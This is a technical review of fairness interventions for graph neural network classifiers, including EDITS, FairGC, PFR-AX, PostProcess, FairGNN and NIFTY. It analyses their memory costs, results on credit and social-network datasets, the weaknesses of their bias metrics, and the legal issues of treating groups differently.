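The most dramatic result, a fall from 43 points to two for GCN on German, should be treated with some caution. About 70% of the clients in German are good credit risks, so a classifier that approved everybody would have an F1 of 82.4%. The GCN trained on the edited graph has the same F1, which suggests that it may approve nearly everyone. AUC would not reveal this, because it depends on how the network ranks people, not on the cut-off for approval.

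Dong and colleagues tuned EDITS only on the two bias measures, so they did not adjust the edit to any backbone. They give one set of bias figures per graph, which implies that all three backbones used the same edited version. Their published code also works this way, with one script that edits and saves the graph and another that trains the classifier. EDITS is therefore model-agnostic in the sense that different models can reuse the same edited graph, and the table is fair evidence that the gain also holds across these three backbones.

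The gain is less reliable when other researchers train their own networks on the saved graphs. *Fair Graph Distillation* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used networks with 256 hidden units per layer instead of 16. On Credit, ΔSP was 2.7 points, compared with 5.4 for their GCN on the unedited graph. On Recidivism, it was 6.7 points, slightly worse than the 6.5 without editing.

### Memory and running time

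EDITS can add an edge between any two nodes, so the search has to store a number for every pair. Memory therefore grows with the square of the number of nodes. *PyGDebias* (Dong, Lei and colleagues, 2024) lists 67,796 nodes for the full Pokec-z graph. That makes 4.6 billion pairs, which take 18.4 GB to store at four bytes each. A list of the graph's edges would take about 7 MB.

The search also needs a gradient for every entry, which doubles the total. RMSprop, the optimiser that Dong and colleagues used, keeps a running average of the same size, which brings the total to 55 GB before any intermediate results. Their graphics card, a Titan RTX, has 24 GB. They give no complexity analysis, and their test graphs were small enough to fit. They removed Pokec users with incomplete profiles, which left 7,659 nodes in Pokec-z and a table of only 0.23 GB. Their largest graph, Credit, has 30,000 nodes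 and needs 3.6 GB per table. *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (2025) reports that EDITS runs out of memory on the full Pokec graphs, even on a more recent card. A version that could only delete edges would avoid the problem because it would need only one number per existing edge.

Time is a smaller obstacle on graphs that fit in memory. In the published logs, editing the Credit graph took 337 seconds, and training a classifier on the original graph took 278. Editing the German graph took 18 seconds, about the same as one training run. An organisation that trains many models on one graph would edit it only once, so editing would soon be a small share of the total computing time. However, *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports that several model-side methods finish training on Credit in a fraction of the time EDITS takes.

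### Whether less biased data gives less biased predictions

EDITS assumes that reducing the two bias measures will reduce the gap in predictions. Dong and colleagues consider this confirmed because the measures and the gap both fell on every graph. But if the measures tracked the gap closely, the graphs with the largest reductions in bias should also have the largest reductions in ΔSP. The last column of the table below averages the reductions in ΔSP across the three backbones.

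| Graph | Reduction in attribute bias | Reduction in structural bias | Reduction in ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 77% | 47% | 28% |
| German | 62% | 66% | 86% |
| Recidivism | 59% | 53% | 50% |
| Pokec-z | 23% | 10% | 58% |
| Pokec-n | 22% | 14% | 68% |
| UCSD34 | 9% | 7% | 78% |

Proportionally, Credit had the largest reduction in attribute bias but the smallest in ΔSP, while UCSD34 had the smallest reductions in both kinds of bias but the second largest in ΔSP. Absolute changes fit the premise better, because German had the largest reductions in both bias and ΔSP, and UCSD34 had the smallest. But attribute bias fell almost 20 times as much on Credit as on Pokec-z, while ΔSP fell by about the same amount, four points on Credit and three and a half on Pokec-z.

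Results within a single graph are similar. As Dong and colleagues lowered the penalty for changing edges from 100 to 1 on German, structural bias fell by only 4%, but ΔSP fell from 34 points to 14. In the published log for Credit, average attribute bias fell by 6%, compared with 77% in the paper, but ΔSP still fell by about three points, nearly as much as in the paper. The bias measures usually move in the same direction as ΔSP, but they are a poor guide to how much it will change.

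One reason is that the Wasserstein distance depends on a feature's scale. Halving every value of a feature halves the distance between the groups, but a network can cancel this by doubling the weight it gives the feature. Only multiplying the feature by zero removes its information. The totals and averages in the published logs imply that EDITS removed four features from each of three graphs, including four of the 13 in Credit. Scale also distorts the measure of structural bias. In the earlier example, averaging over 16 neighbours shrinks the distance between the groups, which looks like less bias, but makes the groups easier to tell apart.

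EDITS also compares the groups one feature at a time, so it can miss features that reveal a person's group only in combination. Dong and colleagues argue that if the distance were zero for every feature, the features would reveal nothing about anyone's group, but this does not hold in such cases. Suppose that half of each group own a home and half have a steady job. In group A, the homeowners are exactly the people with steady jobs, and in group B they are exactly the people without them. The distance is zero for both features, yet anyone who knows both can always tell which group a person is in.

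Finally, the search uses neither labels nor a classifier's errors. If the groups differ equally on two features, EDITS's objective favors suppressing both equally, even if one predicts repayment and the other is useless. The method also cannot reduce ΔEO directly, because that requires labels showing who would repay.

### Replacing the graph with a small synthetic one

Graph condensation, also called distillation, replaces the original graph with a much smaller set of artificial nodes, intended to train a GNN about as well. It has the same appeal as EDITS, and each later training run also takes less compute. But condensation can make unfairness worse. Feng and colleagues found that GCNs trained on condensed versions of Credit, German and Pokec-n had larger parity gaps than GCNs trained on the full graphs.

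Their remedy, Fair Graph Distillation, adjusts the artificial nodes until training on them changes a GNN's weights in nearly the same way as training on the real graph. Artificial nodes have no gender or race, so the method estimates each one's group from its similarity to real members, and penalises variation in these estimates. It computes edges from the artificial nodes' features instead of learning a separate value for every pair of nodes. Across GCN, GraphSAGE and a simplified GCN on five graphs, the penalty reduced ΔSP in all 15 combinations compared with ordinary condensation. ΔSP was lower than with training on the full graph in only ten, and accuracy sometimes fell sharply, from 94% to 70% for GCN on Recidivism. The condensation itself involves training a GNN, so these results do not show that a graph condensed using one GNN architecture would work well for another.

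*FairGC* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer method with its own classifier. It shrinks the Credit graph to about 300 artificial nodes, 1% of its original size, and the other graphs to 5%. The artificial nodes have the same proportions of labels and of groups as the original data. FairGC takes their initial features from a sample of real people, then adjusts them so that a simple network can predict the labels. It then links the nodes, using feature similarity on large graphs. None of these steps uses the original edges.

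Matching the proportions of labels and groups separately does not determine how many people in each group have each label. The earlier lender had 100 applicants in each group, and 100 applicants in total would repay. A condensed version with 20 people would have ten from each group and ten repayers. The repayers could be six from A and four from B, as in the real data, or five from each, or all from A. The stated rule allows all three, although the groups' base rates differ in each case.

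FairGC's classifier combines each node's features with coordinates that describe its position in the artificial graph. The coordinates come from the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from its edges. For the first 40 epochs, training uses softened labels, 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. The training objective does not penalise differences between groups, although Gao and colleagues present the softened labels as a way to learn non-discriminatory boundaries.

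The reported gaps are nevertheless very small. The table compares FairGC with GCond, a standard condensation method, and with a variant that keeps FairGC's classifier but condenses the graph conventionally. AMiner-L is a network of researchers, and the sensitive attribute is the continent of their institution. Each cell gives accuracy, then ΔSP.

| Graph and sensitive attribute | GCond | FairGC's classifier only | FairGC |
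|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-n, gender | 69.4 / 6.0 | 70.2 / 0.5 | 70.9 / 0.4 |
| Pokec-n, region | 69.3 / 3.8 | 70.2 / 0.7 | 70.5 / 0.6 |
| Pokec-z, gender | 63.2 / 5.4 | 63.5 / 2.2 | 64.8 / 0.8 |
| Pokec-z, region | 62.5 / 3.4 | 63.4 / 1.9 | 64.6 / 0.1 |
| Credit, age | 77.8 / 0.6 | 77.5 / 0.4 | 77.9 / 0.2 |
| AMiner-L, continent | 89.3 / 8.1 | 88.7 / 1.6 | 90.8 / 1.1 |

On average, the classifier alone lowers ΔSP from 4.5 points to 1.2, and adding FairGC's condensation lowers it to 0.5, so most of the gain comes from the model side. Gao and colleagues also report a version without the special classifier, but its figures are nearly identical to GCond's, so they do not show what FairGC's condensed graph would do for an ordinary GNN. Gao and colleagues also did not test the condensed graph on several backbones or compare it with Fair Graph Distillation.

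The Credit result is probably uninformative. By Sasaki's counts, 77.9% of the people in Credit have the most common label, so a majority-class predictor would match FairGC's accuracy and have a ΔSP of zero. The results on Pokec and AMiner-L would be more persuasive if they were compared with the same baseline.

Gao and colleagues give no running times, although saving computation is the purpose of condensation. FairGC avoids training a GNN on the full graph, so it should need less computation than methods that match training on the original. It stores edges in a dense table for up to 20,000 artificial nodes and in a sparse table above that. Near this limit, the dense table takes 1.6 GB. At a 5% ratio, 20,000 artificial nodes correspond to an original graph of 400,000 nodes, for which EDITS would need 640 GB for a single table.

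## Repairing inputs or correcting outputs around an unchanged network: PFR-AX and PostProcess

Like EDITS, PFR-AX repairs the data before training. EDITS narrows the difference between two groups' overall distributions, while PFR-AX works pair by pair, moving people from different groups closer together. Merchant and Castillo (2023) developed PFR-AX in *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, along with PostProcess, which instead changes some of the trained network's predictions. Neither method alters the network or its training objective, and neither needs labels. Merchant and Castillo compared both methods with EDITS and with NIFTY, which changes the training objective.

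### How PFR-AX repairs features and edges

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) devised pairwise fair representations (PFR) for tabular data in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*. They argue that people struggle to compare candidates from different groups but can rank candidates within one group. PFR can therefore treat people with the same rank in their own groups as equally deserving. Suppose four women ask for loans of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 euros, and four men ask for 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. If loan size sets the ranking, PFR pairs the woman who asks for 4,000 with the man who asks for 8,000, and so on down the list.

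PFR then looks for new features that make the following sum as small as possible:

(1 − α) × Σ Wˣ(u,v) ‖z_u − z_v‖² + α × Σ Wᶠ(u,v) ‖z_u − z_v‖²

Here z_u is person u's new list of features. Wˣ links people with similar original features, excluding the sensitive attribute, and gives closer pairs more weight. Wᶠ is 1 for two people from different groups in the same band of the rankings, and 0 otherwise. A higher α gives more weight to the cross-group pairs. Giving everybody identical features would make the sum zero, so a constraint forces the new features to vary between people and to differ from one another. Each new feature is a weighted sum of the old ones, and finding the weights is a standard eigenvector problem.

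Lahoti and colleagues wanted rankings that reflect suitability for the decision at hand. Merchant and Castillo had no such judgements, so they ranked people by the size of the requested loan in the German dataset, the largest recent bill in Credit, and spoken language in Pokec-z. The size of a requested loan is weak evidence that someone deserves it, and languages have no natural order, so the pairs that PFR-AX drew together in these tests may not have been equally deserving.

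PFR-AX applies PFR to the features, then repairs the edges in three steps:

1. Compute a DeepWalk embedding, which gives each node 128 numbers. Nodes get similar numbers if short random walks along the edges often lead from one to the other.
2. Apply PFR to these numbers, using the same rankings.
3. Start with an empty graph and link two nodes if each is among the other's closest in the repaired embedding. A node that had ten edges counts its ten closest nodes and stops at ten new edges.

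Any GNN can then train on the new features and edges. The feature repair also works for new applicants, because it applies the same weights to their features and doesn't require knowing their group. The edge repair is harder to extend to them, because DeepWalk has no embedding for someone who was not in the graph.

### Flipping predictions at random

PostProcess approves a randomly chosen share γ of the people in the protected group whom the network rejected. It never rejects anyone the network approved.

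Suppose ten people apply for loans, five from group A and five from the protected group B, and three in each group would repay. In group A, the network approves those three and one applicant who would default. In group B, it approves only two of the three who would repay and rejects the other three applicants.

| Rejected applicants in B whom PostProcess approves | Accuracy | ΔSP (points) | ΔEO (points) |
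|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40 | 33 |
| The one who would repay | 90% | 20 | 0 |
| One who would default | 70% | 20 | 33 |
| The one who would repay and one who would default | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Both who would default | 60% | 0 | 33 |
| All three | 70% | 20 | 0 |

Two flips close the parity gap no matter who gets them, and a third reopens it in B's favour. If the network approves a share a of group A and a smaller share b of group B, the gap closes at γ = (a − b)/(1 − b), which is two thirds here. Accuracy does depend on who gets the flips, and two random flips lower it to 73% on average because most of the people the network rejected would default.

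Choosing whom to flip by score would be better. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that the most accurate way to narrow ΔSP is to approve the highest-scoring rejected members of the disadvantaged group and reject the lowest-scoring approved members of the other. In the example, if the scores are good enough, one flip of each kind brings both approval rates to 60% and accuracy to 100%, although someone in A loses a loan. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove more generally that the best trade-offs come from a fixed threshold for each group, whichever stage enforces fairness, so choosing at random gives up accuracy unnecessarily.

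### Results on four graphs

Merchant and Castillo used German, Credit, the full Pokec-z graph and Penn94, a Facebook network of 41,000 users where the task is to predict graduation year and the sensitive attribute is gender. Only 52% of Penn94's edges connect users of the same gender, while 81% of edges in German and about 95% in Credit and Pokec-z connect members of the same sensitive group. Merchant and Castillo averaged five runs for each backbone and tuned every method for high AUC and smaller gaps than the untreated network's. They also tried deleting the sensitive attribute from the features. For PostProcess, the table uses the γ that gave the smallest gap among values up to 40%. Each cell gives AUC in percent, then ΔSP in points.

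| Graph and backbone | Untreated | Attribute deleted | EDITS | PFR-AX | NIFTY | PostProcess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, GCN | 68.7 / 5.2 | 68.8 / 2.9 | 69.5 / 3.6 | 63.8 / 3.9 | 65.8 / 2.2 | 67.0 / 1.1 |
| German, GraphSAGE | 68.8 / 4.5 | 68.5 / 5.0 | 69.1 / 4.6 | 70.8 / 2.8 | 65.3 / 4.0 | 68.0 / 1.0 |
| German, GIN | 70.9 / 8.6 | 70.7 / 1.5 | 67.5 / 5.6 | 59.0 / 2.6 | 65.4 / 2.1 | 68.0 / 2.9 |
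| Credit, GCN | 72.0 / 2.5 | 68.1 / 6.2 | 70.4 / 2.1 | 72.7 / 1.3 | 71.5 / 3.6 | 71.3 / 1.4 |
| Credit, GraphSAGE | 73.7 / 4.5 | 73.9 / 3.9 | 74.4 / 3.9 | 74.7 / 2.7 | 72.6 / 4.1 | 72.5 / 0.2 |
| Credit, GIN | 73.9 / 2.0 | 71.3 / 0.7 | 70.7 / 0.9 | 71.6 / 1.6 | 71.6 / 3.3 | 73.5 / 0.2 |
| Penn94, GCN | 76.1 / 1.9 | 76.5 / 1.8 | 78.0 / 2.2 | 73.4 / 1.4 | 77.1 / 1.0 | 75.8 / 2.8 |
| Penn94, GraphSAGE | 83.8 / 3.8 | 84.1 / 3.9 | 85.4 / 5.1 | 80.7 / 4.7 | 78.2 / 2.0 | 83.2 / 5.2 |
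| Penn94, GIN | 78.9 / 1.5 | 77.8 / 1.1 | 77.6 / 1.5 | 73.1 / 1.2 | 76.9 / 0.9 | 78.4 / 3.1 |
| Pokec-z, GCN | 70.1 / 0.5 | 70.1 / 0.4 | out of memory | 61.5 / 0.5 | 62.7 / 0.7 | 70.0 / 0.6 |
| Pokec-z, GraphSAGE | 82.8 / 0.9 | 83.0 / 0.4 | out of memory | 77.8 / 0.3 | 80.6 / 0.4 | 82.7 / 1.0 |
| Pokec-z, GIN | 71.2 / 0.4 | 71.0 / 0.1 | out of memory | 64.1 / 0.7 | 66.9 / 0.2 | 71.2 / 0.5 |

PFR-AX and NIFTY each have the lower ΔSP in six of the 12 combinations of dataset and backbone. PFR-AX does better with every backbone on Credit, where NIFTY widens the gap for GCN and GIN. NIFTY does better with every backbone on Penn94. On German, PFR-AX does better with GraphSAGE, and NIFTY does better with GCN and GIN. The untreated gaps on Pokec-z are all below one point, so the order there means little.

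Both methods usually lower accuracy. PFR-AX reduces AUC in nine combinations, by 2 to 12 points, and NIFTY does so in 11, by up to seven points. Merchant and Castillo report that PFR-AX reduces disparity on German by up to 70% while lowering AUC by less than 5%, but their table shows a 70% reduction only for GIN, where AUC falls by 17%.

Much of the damage comes from rebuilding the edges. On Penn94, repairing the edges alone cuts AUC by 7 to 11 points. Friendships there reveal almost nothing about gender but a good deal about graduation year, so rebuilding them can remove little bias but lose a lot of information. On Credit, repairing only the features raises AUC and lowers ΔSP for all three backbones; with GCN, AUC rises from 72.0% to 73.5% and ΔSP falls from 2.5 points to 0.3. With EDITS, by contrast, editing the edges narrowed the gap more than editing the features did.

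PostProcess narrows the statistical parity gap (ΔSP) in all six combinations on German and Credit, lowering AUC by at most three points, but widens it in all six on Penn94 and Pokec-z. It can only raise the protected group's approval rate, so it widens the gap if that group's rate is already higher or if even a small correction overshoots. Deleting the sensitive attribute works better on Pokec-z, where it lowers ΔSP with almost no change in AUC, but on Credit it more than doubles GCN's ΔSP.

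An intervention can reduce ΔSP but increase ΔEO. With GCN on the German dataset, PostProcess cuts ΔSP by four points but raises ΔEO from 1.3 to 3.7.

The untreated gaps also depend heavily on the experimental set-up. A plain GCN on German has a ΔSP of 35 points in the experiments of Li and colleagues, compared with five in those of Merchant and Castillo. Merchant and Castillo drew new splits that cover every node and preserve label proportions, and they evaluated each network at the end of training instead of at its best validation score. A method that greatly reduces the gap under one protocol may have little to correct under another.

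On German, even the five points may be noise, because the test set has only 200 people. If a classifier approved 70% of clients regardless of gender, chance alone would produce an average ΔSP of about five points, even with equal numbers of men and women. Averaging over runs does not remove this, since ΔSP is an absolute value. Credit's test set of 6,000 people gives better evidence, but only about 540 belong to the smaller age group, so differences of a point or two can still arise by chance.

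### Retraining or correcting

PFR-AX affects a network only through its training data, so a lender that adopts it has to retrain every model. On Pokec-z, the PFR calculations took 47 minutes on average, while rebuilding the graph and training a GNN took less than five minutes each. NIFTY took about 22 minutes. Since many networks can share one repaired graph, PFR-AX would take less total time than NIFTY from about the fourth model, not counting the time for DeepWalk. Merchant and Castillo estimate that the time for the eigenvector step grows with the cube of the number of nodes, so doubling the number of nodes would multiply it by eight.

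PostProcess takes almost no time. It needs only the network's predictions and each person's group, so a lender could apply it to a model bought from a supplier. But the lender would have to apply it again to every new batch of applicants. PostProcess cannot make the network better at predicting who will repay, whereas the feature repair apparently did on Credit.

The best evidence for correcting outputs comes from tabular data. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) reports results from 11,000 models, trained mostly on US census records. For each prediction task, Cruz and Hardt took the most accurate model, ignoring fairness, and set a separate approval threshold for each group. They measured fairness by comparing both true positives and false positives across groups. At every level of fairness, the adjusted model matched or beat all the pre-processing and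 model-side methods they tested, one of which took about ten times as long to train as the basic model. Theory predicts this result when a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates, which may not hold for a GNN. Cruz and Hardt did not test graphs, and their thresholds use the scores that PostProcess ignores.

### Treating groups differently at decision time

PostProcess approves some people because of their group, which may be illegal. Lipton and colleagues explain that US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment includes basing decisions explicitly on a protected characteristic, and disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice has an unjustified adverse effect on one group. PostProcess reduces disparate impact by flipping predictions according to group, but this risks disparate treatment.

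Lenders face the same conflict. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on grounds that include sex and age. These are the sensitive attributes in German and Credit. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removes disparate impact from its regulations under the Act from July 21, though the law firm Greenberg Traurig cautions that courts may not accept this reading of the Act. The rule gives lenders less legal reason to equalise outcomes, but they still face legal risk if they treat applicants unequally. The Act permits special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but the rule places new limits on them. On UK law, *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) warns that forcing parity where groups truly differ, as age groups do in financial services, could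 harm the protected group and would probably be unlawful.

Lipton and colleagues reply that hiding group membership from the classifier does not prevent unequal treatment, because a method that uses group membership only in training can reconstruct it from other features. They simulated a company that had always hired based on work experience, where men had more experience than women. A classifier without access to gender came close to equal hiring rates by favouring long hair, and it rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained classifier would have hired. Wilms and Heitz found a similar effect in census data, where a model-side method applied different thresholds to the two groups even though its classifier had no access to the sensitive attribute. In a GNN, edges can also serve as proxies for group membership.

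This reply supports group thresholds more than it supports PostProcess. With a group threshold, an applicant is never rejected while a lower-scoring member of the same group is accepted. PostProcess picks at random which rejections to reverse, so two women with identical records whom the network rejected can receive different final decisions.

PostProcess also requires the lender to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. Some output corrections avoid this, such as the one in *CAFP* (2026), which queries the model twice for each case and averages the answers. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) covers predictors with and without access to the sensitive attribute and finds that those without it are generally less accurate. Correcting their outputs also achieves less fairness in most cases, because the method has to guess each person's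 group.

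## Changing the training objective: FairGNN and NIFTY

Unlike PFR-AX and PostProcess, FairGNN and NIFTY add terms to the training objective, so that the network learns both to predict labels and to treat the groups alike. FairGNN compares the groups with each other and needs to know the group of only a few people. NIFTY flips each person's recorded group and penalises the network if the person's representation changes, which is a weaker test than comparing the groups directly.

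### The parts of FairGNN

Dai and Wang built FairGNN from three networks and a penalty:

- The classifier is a GNN that computes a representation h for each node, followed by a linear layer that turns h into ŷ, the probability of a positive label.
- The estimator is a separate GCN that predicts the group of everyone whose group is unknown.
- The adversary predicts each node's group from h.
- The covariance term penalises any association between ŷ and ŝ, the known or estimated group.

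The full objective is

min (classifier, estimator) max (adversary) L_C + L_E + αL_R − βL_A

L_C is the classifier's error on the labelled nodes, L_E is the estimator's error on the nodes whose group is known, L_R is |Cov(ŝ, ŷ)|, and L_A is the adversary's error. Because L_A is subtracted, the adversary maximises the sum by lowering L_A, while the classifier minimises it by raising L_A.

The covariance is closely related to ΔSP. If a share p of people belong to one group, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups' average predictions. For the earlier lender, with equal groups and approval rates of 62% and 36%, it is 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.065. But ŷ is a probability during training, so a covariance of zero equalises average scores but not necessarily approval rates. If everyone in group A scores 0.55, while half of group B scores 0.9 and half 0.2, both groups average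 0.55, but a cut-off of 0.5 approves all of A and only half of B.

Dai and Wang first train the estimator alone. Each round of joint training then works as follows:

1. The estimator gives everyone of unknown group a probability of belonging to each group.
2. The classifier computes representations and predictions for all nodes.
3. The adversary predicts everyone's group from the representations.
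4. The program computes L_C from the labelled nodes (500 in each Pokec graph), L_E from the nodes with a known group (200), and L_R and L_A from all nodes.
5. The adversary's weights move towards a lower L_A, and the classifier's towards a lower L_C and L_R and a higher L_A. The estimator's weights move mainly towards a lower L_E.

Taken literally, the formula would also let the estimator shrink the two fairness terms by guessing badly. L_E works against this.

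### Filling in missing groups

Closing the gap in predictions between estimated groups can also close the gap between the true groups, even when some of the estimates are wrong. Suppose that 80% of the people the estimator assigns to group A belong to A, and 30% of those it assigns to group B also belong to A. If the estimator's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's predictions, the gap between the estimated groups is half the true gap (0.8 − 0.3), so eliminating the estimated gap eliminates the true one. Dai and Wang prove a similar result for representations.

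FairGNN's proof assumes that, among people who truly belong to the same group, the estimator's guesses are independent of h. The paper describes this as generally true because the estimator and the network that produces h share no weights. However, both networks use the same graph. Someone in region A whose friends mostly live in region B is likely to get a wrong estimate, and message passing also gives them a representation typical of B.

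On Pokec-z, the method nevertheless worked well when few nodes had a known group, and raising their number from 200 to 3,000 hardly changed ΔSP. Removing the estimator made ΔSP much larger. Replacing the GCN estimator with a network that ignored edges lowered the AUC of its guesses from 0.80 to 0.69 but made ΔSP only slightly worse. Beutel, Chen and colleagues had already found in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (2017) that adversarial training needs little data on group membership, though the distribution of that data affects which notion of fairness the adversary enforces.

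Region is easy to estimate on Pokec-z, where 95% of edges connect users in the same region. In Penn94, only 52% of friendships join users of the same gender, so an estimator of gender would have to rely on other features. Estimation also raises a privacy problem, since it infers what people chose not to disclose.

### FairGNN's original results

Dai and Wang tested FairGNN with two backbones. Each cell gives accuracy, ΔSP and ΔEO, averaged over five runs.

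| Graph | GCN | GCN with FairGNN | GAT | GAT with FairGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 70.2 / 9.9 / 9.1 | 70.0 / 0.9 / 1.7 | 70.4 / 9.1 / 8.4 | 70.1 / 0.5 / 0.8 |
| Pokec-n | 70.5 / 9.6 / 12.8 | 70.1 / 0.8 / 1.1 | 70.3 / 9.4 / 12.0 | 70.0 / 0.6 / 0.8 |
| NBA | 71.2 / 7.9 / 17.8 | 71.1 / 1.0 / 1.2 | 71.9 / 10.2 / 15.9 | 71.5 / 0.7 / 0.7 |

Accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. Five earlier debiasing methods, none of them designed for GNN classifiers, were 2 to 5 points less accurate than the GCN on Pokec-z and still had a ΔSP of 2 to 6 points. The NBA gaps are too small to trust, because the test set is so small that chance alone would give an unbiased classifier an average ΔSP of about 6 points.

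Dai and Wang varied both weights with a GAT on Pokec-z. (Their analysis swaps the letters; here α always multiplies the covariance.) Raising α from 1 to 100 steadily lowered ΔSP, while raising β from 0.0001 to 1 lowered it at first and then increased it. They attribute the increase to the difficulty of optimising the classifier when the adversary has too much influence. Accuracy hardly changed as long as α was at most 20 and β at most 0.01, but fell rapidly at much higher values. With only one of the two terms, ΔSP was much larger than with both, but still much smaller than for a plain GNN.

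### Why adversarial training can be unstable

Adversarial training may not converge, because each network's best response changes whenever the other is updated. In a minimal version, x measures how strongly, and in which direction, the representation encodes the group, and y is the weight the adversary gives it. The adversary is trained to increase xy and the classifier to decrease it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where the representation contains no group information.

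Suppose x starts at 1 and y at 0. The adversary learns a positive weight, and the classifier responds by pushing x below zero, so that the adversary's rule gets the groups backwards. The adversary then reverses its rule, the classifier reverses x again, and the cycle repeats. If both update at the same time with a step size of 0.1, they spiral away from the resting point. Their distance from it grows by 0.5% per step and doubles in about 140 steps.

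*Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) warns that such cycles can occur no matter how powerful the adversary is. One remedy is to train the adversary fully before each step of the classifier, which takes more computation. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) repeated adversarial training with 100 random seeds on an artificial problem that has a perfectly fair and almost perfectly accurate solution. The training was unstable and rarely produced a truly fair representation.

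Even when the result is stable, an adversary's failure to recover the sensitive attribute does not prove that the representations contain no information about it. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021), a classifier with the same design as the adversary could not recover the attribute from the raw representations, but succeeded after a standard rescaling.

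FairGNN's adversary is a linear classifier, which learns nothing about group membership if the groups have the same average representation, even if they differ in spread. Dai and Wang's proof of parity assumes the best possible adversary, so it does not cover their experiments. They added the covariance term partly because adversarial training is unstable. This term also compares only averages, but it does not need an adversary.

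### How NIFTY works

In *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning*, Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) define fairness differently, requiring that changing a person's sensitive attribute should not change the decision. They treat this as a form of stability, like resistance to small errors in the data, and designed NIFTY to provide both.

In every epoch, NIFTY creates altered versions of each node. One version has the sensitive attribute flipped and everything else unchanged. Another has random noise added to its other features, each with a probability of 10%, and loses each of its edges with a probability of 0.1%. The network computes a representation z from the original and z̃ from an altered version, and a similarity loss penalises the difference:

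L_S = ½ [D(t(z), z̃) + D(t(z̃), z)]

D is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, and t is a small extra layer that maps one representation onto the other. In each pair, training adjusts only the first entry and treats the second as fixed. The full objective is (1 − λ)L_C + λL_S, with λ = 0.6 in all the main experiments.

Cosine distance ignores the length of a representation. The representations (1, 1) and (3, 3) point in the same direction, so the distance between them is zero, but a classifier that approves people whose two numbers add up to more than 4 would reject the first and approve the second.

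NIFTY also normalises weights. Agarwal and colleagues write a GNN layer as

new h_u = σ(W_a h_u + W_n Σ h_v)

where W_a acts on the node's own representation and W_n on the sum over its neighbours. They divide W_a by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a list of numbers, so that it cannot enlarge a difference between two versions of a node. Flipping the attribute changes the input by 1, and their bound then limits the change in the representation to 1. But a change of that size may still be enough to reverse a decision. In a GCN, which uses one matrix for a node and its neighbours together, normalising that matrix also restricts what the neighbours contribute.

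Agarwal and colleagues tested the two components separately with a GCN on Recidivism. The flip rate is the share of test predictions that change when the sensitive attribute is flipped.

| | AUC (%) | Flip rate (%) | ΔSP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.5 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Normalisation only | 80.0 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Similarity loss only | 84.8 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Both | 81.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The similarity loss did more for fairness and cost much less AUC than the normalisation.

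### Why passing the flip test does not equalise approvals

Suppose a lender's network ignores gender and approves anyone who has spent at least five years in their current job, which is true of 70% of men and 40% of women. Flipping everyone's gender would change no representation or decision, so the flip rate is zero and the similarity loss penalises nothing, even though ΔSP is 30 points.

The example also contradicts a step in Agarwal and colleagues' theory. They argue that if flipping the attribute leaves a representation unchanged, the representation contains no information about the group. In the example, flipping gender leaves job tenure unchanged, but tenure still contains information about gender, since with equal numbers of men and women, 64% of the people with five years or more are men.

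Their own experiments include a similar case. They report no flip rate for FairGNN because it does not take the sensitive attribute as an input, so flipping the attribute cannot affect it. Its ΔSP on German was still 38 points.

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, make two objections to flipping one person's attribute alone. The neighbours' attributes also influence the prediction, and the person's own attribute may have shaped their other features and edges. Race, for example, can affect where someone lives and whom they know. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) likewise concludes that flipping works only if the attribute has no causal effect on the rest of the data, which is rarely true.

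A proper counterfactual test changes a person's sensitive attribute and any other features that would have differed as a result. If a woman with four years in her job would have had seven as a man, the five-year rule fails the test. Ma and colleagues' method, GEAR, trains a generative network to produce neighbourhoods altered in this way, but this requires assumptions about what causes what.

Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that it essentially is. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that for any classifier that satisfies parity but ignores causal assumptions, one can construct a causal account that fits the data and under which the classifier is counterfactually unfair.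 NIFTY's flip test is weaker than the notion of counterfactual fairness they are debating.

### Running on any backbone and helping on any backbone

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) calls its method model-agnostic because it can be applied to any model trained by gradient descent. FairGNN and NIFTY are model-agnostic in much the same sense. NIFTY's original tests give the better evidence on whether the benefit carries over to other backbones, because they cover five. Besides the three familiar ones, they include Jumping Knowledge (JK), which combines the outputs of several layers, and Infomax, which trains node representations to share information with a summary of the whole graph.

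| Graph | Backbone | AUC (%) | Flip rate (%) | ΔSP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | 74.0 → 70.3 | 21.4 → 1.1 | 41.9 → 15.1 |
| | GIN | 72.7 → 69.5 | 8.4 → 0.1 | 14.9 → 4.4 |
| | GraphSAGE | 74.5 → 70.5 | 8.4 → 0.0 | 23.8 → 6.1 |
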